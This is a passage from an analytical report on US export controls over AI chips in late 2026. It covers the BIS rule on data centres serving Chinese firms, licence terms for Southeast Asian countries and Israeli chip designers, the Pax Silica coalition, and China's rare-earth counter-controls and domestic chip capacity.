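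Before shipping, the supplier must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies or investors own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume the supplier knew about the forbidden use. A Malaysian operator that wants more Nvidia chips must therefore collect information on its customers' ownership to a standard BIS sets, even though the formal duty is the supplier's.

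The chips do not have to move for the rule to apply. American export law treats a change in the use or user of an item within one country as a "transfer", which can need a licence just as an export can. Suppose that a Malaysian company installed 2,000 H100s in the state of Johor in 2025, when it could buy them freely:

1. In November 2026 its customers are Malaysian banks and a Japanese carmaker. None of them is headquartered in an embargoed country, so the company can carry on as before.
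2. In January 2027 the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI company rents 500 of the chips. They count towards the threshold because the parent is Chinese, but 500 × 16,000 is only 8 million TPP.
3. In June the subsidiary asks for 300 more, which would bring the total to 12.8 million TPP. The Malaysian company must now get authorization from BIS before it agrees.
4. The company offers the extra 300 chips at a site in Indonesia instead. If the two sites are linked, the total is still 12.8 million and it still needs authorization.

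A takeover could have the same effect as a new contract. If a Chinese group bought the carmaker, the carmaker's chips would probably start to count, even if it kept running the same programs.

None of these steps has to involve an American company. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if the use of their computing power changes (National Law Review, 2026). This holds even if the current owner took no part in the original sale (Morrison Foerster).

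Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips could put an operator that has to replace them every few years out of business, so BIS does not need a way to switch off the old ones.

BIS also now maintains that its 2023 restriction on chips exported "for" a Chinese company always applied when a Chinese company was the real purchaser, or when one remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It invited companies that had read the restriction more narrowly to report their own violations. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier projects contestable. If BIS is right, some of the renting that people in the industry thought was legal depended on illegal shipments. Either way, data-centre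 owners in Malaysia and Singapore have learned that BIS can interpret an old rule more broadly after they have built.

### Five countries, the Emirates and Israel's chip designers

A second clause requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. It also covers transfers between companies within these countries. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to China. In reviewing applications, it will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's own export controls work and how far that country's government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS can add other countries later.

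Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided the supplier reports the transactions every month, listing the parties and their parent companies, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the final destination. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

The security argument for the difference is that American companies are easier for BIS to inspect and punish, and they too need a licence to provide large amounts of compute to Chinese customers. But the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in five growing markets, whether or not the Malaysian competitor has done anything wrong. It resembles the supply condition on H200 sales to China in this respect, and is equally suited to the audit that the Cairo Review proposed.

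The United Arab Emirates has separate terms, under which shipments need a licence unless they involve only companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved in advance. In July 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates*, the Commerce Department approved the Emirati government and certain companies to receive AI chips without licences. The department cited the country's military partnership with the United States and its commitment to prevent diversion. It also said the Emirates had reaffirmed a promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

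An approved Emirati company now has easier access to chips than a Singaporean one, although Singapore has its own export-control law. The Emirati government helped set these terms over more than a year of negotiation. But it offered much more than safe storage of the chips, including investment in American data centres, and a country with less money to invest could not have made the same bargain.

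A third set of restrictions concerns chip designers. Since early 2025, BIS has presumed that certain advanced logic chips are restricted AI chips unless the factory shows otherwise, partly to stop companies from ordering chips for Huawei under another name. The November rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is from China, certain other restricted countries or one of the five newly listed countries.

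It also requires a licence for certain advanced chips, whatever their destination, unless their designer is "approved" or "authorized". To be authorized, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly close American partners. Israel, which has many chip designers, is in neither group. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli companies that BIS has not already approved.

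Most of the factories and packaging plants concerned are Taiwanese. If TSMC makes a restricted chip for an unapproved Israeli designer to use in Israel, TSMC needs Washington's permission to deliver it. Neither Taiwan's government nor Israel's decides which designers are approved.

### The case for the rule

Washington's argument starts from a real inconsistency, which is that a Chinese AI company could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but could rent them in Johor to train a model. If the aim is to limit what Chinese companies can do with advanced chips, the chips' location makes little difference. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

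American officials also suspected that chips themselves were being diverted. They had spent two years investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. BIS put the company on a trade blacklist the week after the rule appeared.

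Uneven export-control laws in Southeast Asia add to Washington's case. Singapore and Malaysia have such laws, but Thailand has not fully implemented its system and Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws, as the economist Maria Monica Wihardja explains in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. A company that re-exports chips from a country without an export-control law may face no clear legal consequence there. This legal gap justifies American caution about Indonesia better than it justifies putting Singapore on the same list.

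Direct US sales to China weaken the argument further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a policy of refusing licences for certain chips with case-by-case review, the standard Singaporean buyers now also face. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about 1,200 times the number of H100s a Malaysian data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

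The administration has a partial answer, since H200s are older than Blackwell chips and Chinese buyers must meet conditions on testing and customer screening. But the 12 million TPP threshold does not distinguish between chip generations, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to rent 800 old H100s to a Chinese customer that may have a licence to import thousands of H200s. American officials want to decide how much compute China gets and who earns money from it, and the rule makes more sense as a way to keep that control than as a consistent limit on Chinese AI.

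### How the governments and markets responded

The four Southeast Asian governments answered within days, and none of the statements that newspapers reported disputed Washington's right to make the rule.

Singapore mainly defended its reputation. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, quotes the government as saying it does not condone companies using their link with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was more careful about sovereignty. He pointed out that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but offered to help American officials check companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

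Wong also explained that although Singapore accounts for 22% of Nvidia's reported chip revenue, only 1% of the chips are in use there, because companies buy through Singapore and ship most of the chips straight to other countries. His government was less worried about losing some of that trade than about supplies for Singapore's own companies and data centres. It said it tracks the chips in those centres.

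Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply, though he was unsure how the rule would affect their financing. He had already announced that they must disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government was prepared and would examine data centres more closely because it did not want the country to become a route to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about its effects. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026) had found no statement from Brazil's government as of 17 November.

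These responses are much milder than the Dutch ones to the MATCH Act, perhaps because the four governments had less to bargain with, or because they also dislike smuggling, or at least being known for it. Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary after a request from the FBI, and Singapore's police had opened their own investigation in February 2025. It would be wrong to treat this cooperation as reluctant obedience, but it doesn't show that the governments agreed that the United States should license Malaysian data centres, because no government could reject the rule and keep its chip supply.

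Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell nearly 20% the day after the rule came out, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, which summarises a report by The Edge Malaysia. Malaysia has approved about $95 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. One analyst told The Edge that an earlier American chip rule had delayed project awards by six or seven months.

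Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected months of delays for new projects with Chinese links. Lenders will not finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive, and some Malaysian deals were on hold before the rule appeared. He thought companies could keep using AI through American cloud providers, but that the rule would set back the region's hopes of hosting the data centres itself.

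The rule hurts some organisations in the region more than others. A Thai bank that rents computing power from Google may notice no change, but a Thai telephone company that wants to own its chips now needs a licence. So does a public research institute, or a government that wants a national AI system under its own control. The rule thus makes it harder for these countries to reduce their dependence on American cloud companies, a step that might otherwise let an outside state escape rules of this kind.

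### What say foreigners had

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS considers public comments. Anyone can comment until 19 January 2027, including foreign companies and governments. A Malaysian operator could argue that the threshold is too low or the definition of linked data centres too vague, and BIS might amend the rule. But operators have to comply in the meantime, and BIS doesn't have to accept the argument.

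The comment period for the 2025 framework was more generous in practice, because nobody had to comply until it closed. Under the November 2026 rule, existing data centres with Chinese customers have only 29 days between the end of the comment period and their licensing deadline, so they have to prepare an application before they can know whether BIS will change the requirements.

The Tech Portal notes that an advance report listed Norway and South Africa among the countries that would need licences, but accounts of the published rule left them out. If the report was accurate, Washington was open to persuasion before it published the rule, though it is unclear who persuaded it. Nvidia lobbied against the rule but did not stop it.

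The day after the announcement, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements to give users in Singapore continued "trusted access" to American technology. Such talks may well produce faster licences or an exemption for approved companies, as they did for the Emirates. But Washington had already decided that the rule would apply to Singapore, and the talks were about how it would apply. Singapore was put on the list even though it had joined Pax Silica, Washington's partnership on AI supply chains, eleven months earlier.

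The licensing criteria give governments some influence over how BIS treats their companies. Thailand could implement its export-control law, and Indonesia could pass one. Wihardja sees the rule as a useful wake-up call for that reason, and stricter local controls might make the region more attractive to investors. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or additions to its trade blacklist. Import restrictions would go further than withholding chips, because they would punish exporters that have nothing to do with chips.

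### Sales abroad or conduct abroad?

Defenders can describe the whole rule as terms of sale that a buyer may decline. In this view, Washington has regulated only American products and the companies that choose to use them, and Malaysia can still run its data centres as it likes on other chips.

The description fits the licence requirement for the five countries reasonably well, at least where an American company is selling its own goods. If BIS refuses a licence, a Brazilian buyer doesn't get the chips, but the United States has not told it how to behave. The 2025 national ceilings were severe, and no country in the middle tier had agreed to them, but they were also mainly limits on sales. Most of their effect would have come from chips not being delivered.

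It fits the data-centre clause badly. That clause applies to a Malaysian company, its Singaporean customer and chips that have not moved, and it forbids a service that Malaysian law allows. Only BIS, not the Malaysian government, can authorize the contract. The 2025 certificates would have done something similar to German and Japanese cloud companies. In the designers' case, the United States is regulating a sale from Taiwan to Israel.

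How far a buyer has accepted such terms depends partly on when it bought. From 19 November 2026, a supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's authorization. A data-centre owner that buys with that notice has at least agreed to a known condition, though possibly because it had no alternative. An owner that filled a building in Johor in 2025 got no such notice, and Washington added the condition after the owner had paid for the chips, borrowed against the income from them and signed contracts with customers.

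## Pax Silica: does membership of the club bring a say?

The day before BIS released its data-centre rule, ten governments signed a joint statement in San Francisco on protecting the AI supply chain. They included the United States, along with Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, whose companies the rule would affect. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to make its partners less dependent on China for minerals, chips and other things that AI needs. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs it.

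Pax Silica matters to the claim that authority over chips is dispersed because its members include India, the Philippines and other countries that control no chokepoint in the supply chain. If membership gave them a say in decisions about chips, authority would be spread more widely than the Dutch and Korean cases suggest.

### What the members have promised

Governments join by signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a text of about 500 words. In it, they "encourage" joint projects, "intend" to strengthen their cooperation and "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration creates no vote, secretariat or budget, and no procedure for admitting or expelling members. It also doesn't require governments to consult each other before acting.

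The passage closest to export controls recognises the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies". Each government therefore keeps its own policy, and the United States can still write BIS rules alone.

Because the text is so loose, members give up little by joining. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, announced that his country was joining and lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same June visit to Washington, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). Members can also keep working with China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* reports that, days after their governments signed the San Francisco statement, the Australian and Singaporean prime ministers discussed AI cooperation with Chinese leaders. Kazakhstan belongs both to Pax Silica and to a rival AI organisation that China founded in July 2026.

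### Who belongs and how they got in

Seven countries signed at the launch, according to Kertai's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* leaves Israel out of the signatories, while Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, which attended without signing. The Atlantic Council gives eleven, which matches the membership a few months later, after India, Qatar, Sweden and the Emirates had joined.

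The largest expansion came at a summit in Washington in June 2026. The State Department listed ten new signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), although the deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, had spoken of nine. The new signatories included Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, for which the Commission signed. Investing News Network (2026) counted 24 signatories in July, Kertai counted 25 in August and The Standard counted 26 in November.

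Taiwan has never signed the Pax Silica declaration. It attended the launch as a "guest contributor" alongside the EU, Canada and the OECD (Chen, Wu and Gorin, *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026*), and was still a non-signatory participant at the June summit (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Taiwan and the United States issued a separate joint statement about the declaration in January. This arrangement is probably because the members do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state. As a result, Taiwan, whose government has jurisdiction over most of the world's AI chip production, takes part on different terms from Costa Rica.

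The coalition has no published criteria for admitting members. The Atlantic Council infers that countries get in by supplying something the other members can't, and the membership fits that explanation fairly well.

| Contribution | Signatories | What they bring |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and materials | Netherlands, Japan, Germany | Lithography machines, photoresists, precision components |
| Chips and chip design | United States, South Korea, Israel, United Kingdom | AI chips, memory, specialised designs |
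| Minerals | Australia, India, Philippines | Rare earths, mineral processing, copper and nickel reserves |
| Capital | United Arab Emirates, Qatar | Sovereign wealth funds and energy |
| Sites | United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Philippines | A planned 5-gigawatt campus, 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, a planned industrial hub |

These contributions give members very different amounts of leverage. No other member could replace ASML's machines if the Netherlands withheld them, but Washington could look for another investor if Qatar withheld its money. Signing the declaration did not change either country's position. The Dutch government already had its veto over EUV machines when it joined, and the Philippines gained no comparable power by signing.

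### The San Francisco Declaration

The statement of 15 November 2026 is called the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Tulsa Today printed its full text with the State Department's note. All seven founding members signed it, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The governments agreed that sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure need protection, and called protecting both "a shared endeavor". Sensitive technologies cover goods, software, materials, knowledge and the means of producing them, if acquiring them would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage over the participants". Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks, energy systems and the digital platforms that run them.

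These definitions are broad, and the text has no attached list of technologies and names no hostile actor. Two governments could sign it and still disagree about whether it covers an older lithography machine or a Chinese-owned port terminal. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* reports that the signatories agreed to share a list of high-priority technologies, but the published text contains no such promise.

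The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It leaves the practical work to working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in key sectors
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI.

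*Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that the governments discussed what these groups could deliver over the next six months, which would mean results by about May 2027.

The partners kept a minor choice of their own in one footnote. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that the US government now calls AI "super intelligence" because President Trump signed an executive order renaming it. The declaration uses the new term, with a note that for some participants it means artificial intelligence.

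Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission had signed the founding declaration, but not this one. The Financial Times reported on 16 November that it expected them to sign within the week, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. It also reported that some EU members feared Washington's proposed rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. None of the four appears to have signed by early December. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), an article in the minor outlet Bureaucracy Times, still counted only the United States and nine partners on 3 December.

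### The chip rule one day later

The rule BIS released on 16 November put Singapore and the Emirates under licence terms and left Israeli chip designers unable to qualify for "authorized" status.

Singapore probably knew that something was coming. Within hours of the rule's release, its ministries said they had "been engaging the relevant US authorities on the scope and implementation of the measure", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. This suggests contact before the release, but it does not show that Singapore had seen the rule when it signed the declaration a day before the release, or that Washington changed anything at its request.

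Singapore got a conversation about "trusted access" for its companies, while American companies in Singapore got an exemption. Singtel, a Singaporean telecoms company, rents out AI chips mainly to public bodies and researchers in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. It has installed two-thirds of its planned 6 megawatts of capacity and now needs American clearance for the rest. Singtel expects a minimal effect, so the immediate harm may be small, but it still needs a foreign government's permission to expand what it calls a "sovereign AI platform".

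The members had also promised to cooperate on enforcement, but Singapore has complained of getting little help. Its police needed information from Supermicro, an American server maker, for their investigation of the cloud company Megaspeed, and received very little, digital minister Josephine Teo explained in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. BIS will now judge licences for Singapore partly on how well its government cooperates, but Singapore has no similar way to make Washington keep its own promise to cooperate.

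The Emirates had much less reason to be surprised. The November terms appear to largely continue the arrangement of July 2026, when BIS also moved the country into a more favourable export group (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). The Emirati firms G42 and Core42 no longer need licences for AI chips, nor do American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI (Freifeld, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, 2026). The Commerce Department credited the Emirates with help against Iran and with investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, both of which the country could have offered without joining Pax Silica.

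It is unclear whether Washington warned Israel. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) presented the declaration as a landmark on the same day that BIS restricted Israeli designers. The other six partners did not face new licence requirements for chips sent to their territory, but the clause on data centres that serve Chinese companies applies in every country.

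Different parts of the US government produced the two documents. The State Department runs Pax Silica, while the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule and the Commerce Department issued it. A partner could reach an understanding with Helberg's office without any contact with the officials drafting chip controls. Domestic events may also have affected the timing, because the rule came about a week after news broke of a scandal involving Nvidia and Megaspeed.

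Washington could defend its secrecy by arguing that if a partner government hears of a control in advance, its companies may hear too and rush to buy. Samsung's large memory shipments to China in December 2024, just before an American deadline, show that this worry is realistic. But secrecy does not explain why Singapore, a founding member, ended up with the same licence requirement as Malaysia, a non-member. Membership might have spared Singapore worse treatment, or might get it licences faster, but so far there is no public evidence of either.

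### Wider participation or a new hierarchy

Pax Silica looks most inclusive when compared with the Biden administration's tiers. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates resented being put in the middle tier, according to the Atlantic Council. In Pax Silica, they sign the same text as Japan and the United Kingdom. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called the offer of access to the full range of AI technology a reversal of the earlier policy, and noted in March that the offer had no licensing requirements "yet". Membership has also more than tripled in a year.

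The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 members as of June, none of them in Africa. Thirty-five countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, committing to growth-friendly policies over strict AI regulation. They made a promise about their own laws, but the statement gave them no say over American chip rules.

Critics object mainly to the terms of membership. Cytera's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China* quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who sums up American policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The exemption for American data-centre companies and the direct sales of Nvidia's H200 to China both fit that description. Cytera wants the coalition to define who qualifies as a partner and what each partner must do. Without such criteria, a country that Washington turns away has no standard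 to appeal to.

The benefits also favour buying American. Members get a "concierge" service to help them acquire US AI products, but non-American companies appear to be ineligible for the consortia that sell those products under a Commerce Department export programme, according to the Atlantic Council. There is also little money. In June IO+ described a $250 million Pax Silica fund as established, while Bureaucracy Times still called it proposed in December. Even if Washington pays out the full amount, it would equal about one three-thousandth of the $750 billion the world was expected to spend on data centres in 2026.

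Members do not agree on what the coalition is for. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Helberg has called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnerships with the United States instead, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica*. If the Commission joined to reduce Europe's dependence and Helberg recruited it to deepen a partnership, the declaration's vague wording let both sign without resolving that disagreement.

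### The planned hub in the Philippines

The Philippines joined in April 2026, hoping to move from low-margin chip packaging into processing its own copper, nickel and other minerals. The state-run Bases Conversion and Development Authority set aside 1,620 hectares at New Clark City, in Capas, for an industrial hub. It projected $10 billion of initial investment and nearly 190,000 jobs. That is about $53,000 per job, far less than chip factories and data centres usually cost per employee, so the jobs figure probably includes many indirect jobs.

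Advocacy groups oppose the plan, warning that it could displace farmers and indigenous communities who lack formal recognition of their ancestral lands, Investing News Network reports. More than 30% of Capas is productive farmland. The authority's promise to run the hub on clean energy is also disputed, because solar farms large enough to supply it would need more than a thousand additional hectares. Without that land, the hub would probably depend heavily on fossil fuels.

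A Philippine agency chose the site, so the protesters' main dispute is with their own government rather than with Washington. Their case still matters to whether a state's membership shows that its people consent. Buchanan and Keohane argued that a state's agreement cannot by itself make an institution legitimate to the people who live under it, and the Philippine government, which signed, may also move people off their land. The communities would have a stronger say if Philippine law recognised their land claims before construction began, but the coalition's declarations do not require this.

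### Legislature, consultative body or bargaining forum?

Pax Silica has no votes and makes no binding rules. The US government, acting alone, issued the only measure that changed Pax Silica members' access to chips in November 2026.

Consultation is harder to rule out. Officials meet regularly, and Singapore was already talking to Washington about the chip rule when it appeared. But a consultative body routinely asks its members for their views before a decision. Singapore's talks seem to have been directly between the two governments, and after the rule appeared they were about how BIS would apply it.

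The coalition works best as a bargaining forum. At the June summit, officials from at least two dozen countries looking for partnerships and investment met company executives and investors, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). In San Francisco the Emirati delegate met executives from the security company CrowdStrike and the tunnelling firm The Boring Company. The Dutch used their accession to show goodwill while they fought a bill in Congress. How much a government can gain from such meetings depends mainly on what it brings, and the Emirates brought far more than the Philippines could.

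The working groups could change this if they let members see planned American controls early. The group on security and resilience would be a natural place to discuss a draft BIS rule, and members' objections would matter more if Washington had to answer them in writing before publication. Members would still have no vote, but with such a process Singapore could have argued against its place on the list before BIS announced it.

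## China's response: counter-controls, domestic chips and access through third countries

China is the largest country subject to the supplier states' restrictions on AI chips, and it can respond in ways that Malaysia and Brazil cannot. It refines most of the world's rare earths, its own factories make AI chips, and its companies still get American computing power through other countries. If these responses made the restrictions ineffective, the supplier states would have much less authority than either side of the argument assumes.

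### The rare-earth rules of October 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, especially in strong permanent magnets. Chipmaking machines need these magnets in the motors that position wafers. China accounts for about 60% of rare-earth mining, 90% of processing and 94% of magnet production, according to the Hindustan Times. *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, puts China's share of refining capacity at about 70%. Whether the share is 70% or 90%, most buyers have no quick substitute for Chinese supply.

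Beijing first used this position through ordinary export controls. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the United States. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for American chip rules issued that month, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a requirement it did not later suspend, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

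On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry, known as MOFCOM, went much further with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), which also covered foreign companies selling foreign-made goods to other foreign countries. Suppose a Japanese company makes a motor for chipmaking machines and sells it to a Dutch toolmaker. The rule would have worked as follows:

1. The company checks whether the motor contains a listed material. Neodymium magnets with the rare earth dysprosium are on the list, and so are parts that contain them.
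2. It works out how much of the motor's value comes from listed Chinese rare earths. The threshold is 0.1%, so €1 of Chinese dysprosium in a €1,000 motor is enough.
3. It applies to MOFCOM for a permit, with documents whose Chinese version is the definitive one. It also gives the Dutch buyer a declaration of the Chinese content, which warns the buyer that its own exports may need a permit.
4. MOFCOM decides. It would normally refuse a military user, a company on its blacklist or a subsidiary that such a company owns by 50% or more. It would judge equipment for making advanced chips case by case, along with AI research that had potential military uses.

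The Japanese and Dutch governments have no part in the decision. A second clause covered magnets and other listed goods that foreign factories made with Chinese rare-earth technology. A third covered the resale of Chinese goods from one foreign country to another.

### How closely China copied the American method

The law firm Jones Day (2025) identified Chinese versions of three American export-control rules in the October measures: the minimum-content, foreign direct product and 50% ownership rules. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Chinese law already allowed such controls, but the government had not made clear how it would apply them abroad. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes the notice as MOFCOM's first use of the power.

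| | United States | China's October 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods with home content | For sales to China, usually above 25% of value | Listed magnets, coating materials and parts, from 0.1% of value |
| Foreign goods made with home technology | Advanced chips and chipmaking machines, among others | Listed goods made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet technology |
| Companies owned by blacklisted firms | From 50% ownership, under a rule of September 2025 | From 50% ownership |
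| Destinations | Vary by rule, but mostly China and other restricted countries | Everywhere outside mainland China |

China's content threshold was 250 times lower than the usual American one, although the MATCH Act would reduce the American threshold to zero for some machines. China's rule also applied to sales between any two countries, whereas most American rules on foreign-made goods apply only when the destination or buyer is restricted. Criddle's objection to imposing norms on people who never endorsed them therefore applies at least as strongly to China's rule as to the American ones.

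The two governments' ability to enforce their rules is harder to compare. BIS can cut a foreign company off from American tools and software, and companies have obeyed it for years. MOFCOM could cut a company off from magnets and Chinese customers, but it has never had to enforce the clauses on foreign-made goods, because China suspended them on 7 November 2025, before they were due to take effect on 1 December.

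### What China got for suspending them

The suspension followed a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi in South Korea in late October 2025. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) describes two Chinese concessions. China suspended six notices from October, including the one on foreign-made goods, and its ban on selling gallium and similar materials to the United States.

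In return, Washington reportedly agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule, which BIS had issued ten days before China's notice. The rule extended American restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by firms on BIS's trade blacklist. Washington also held back some tariffs on Chinese goods, including an extra 100% tariff due to start that November, according to Exame.

The truce was originally meant to last a year. On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension of the October rules by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the suspension of the gallium ban to 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out to Voice of America that China still requires general export licences and forbids sales to the American military. Beijing has therefore kept its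 legal framework for export controls, and can restore the suspended ones by letting the suspensions expire.

China gained more from this exchange than any American ally has gained by objecting to a chip rule. It got the United States to delay an export control within weeks of threatening the supply of magnets, though the threat may not have been the only reason, since the tariff dispute was part of the same bargain. Dutch ministers lobbied for months and may have helped to soften one provision of the MATCH Act, and South Korea could not save its companies' factory authorizations.

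The American data-centre rule of November 2026 shows the limits of this leverage. Chinese officials had warned Washington against further chip restrictions the week before, according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, but BIS issued the rule anyway. China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. A week later, however, Beijing extended the gallium suspension.

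Beijing may be saving its response for the January negotiations, particularly since Washington announced plans on 25 November for a new 20% tariff on China. So far, though, rare earths have given China leverage in large trade deals but not the power to block each American chip rule.

### Nexperia and the leverage of ordinary factories

China also has leverage over much simpler chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes basic chips for cars and appliances. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended that blacklisting to Nexperia. On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia because it feared that production and know-how would move to China.

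Within days Beijing barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. Nexperia sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, and carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of shortages. China began exempting exports for civilian use after the Trump–Xi meeting, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

Many companies can package cheap car chips, so this work is not a chokepoint in the way EUV lithography is. But they could not replace Nexperia's Chinese plants within a few weeks, and that delay was enough to put pressure on the Dutch government. It suspended its Nexperia order in under two months, whereas it has kept its ban on selling EUV machines to China since 2019. A deal between the United States and China made it possible for exports to resume.

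### How many AI chips China can make

Counter-controls can make American restrictions more harmful to the United States, but China would need its own chips to escape those restrictions. Epoch AI estimates China's progress by comparing Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC to manufacture its chips. Epoch AI expresses total computing power as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide it.

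| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of 2026 output, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers, in quadrillion operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |
| Transistors per square millimetre in the latest process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. The total computing power of its 2026 output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range. These figures come from published specifications, and the gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature.

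Huawei's disadvantage is smaller after accounting for price. If the best version of the Ascend 950 costs $20,000, which is a guess, a $40,000 B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and has roughly the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei can also connect 384 chips in one high-speed system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's. A customer with enough money and electricity can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, provided Huawei can deliver enough.

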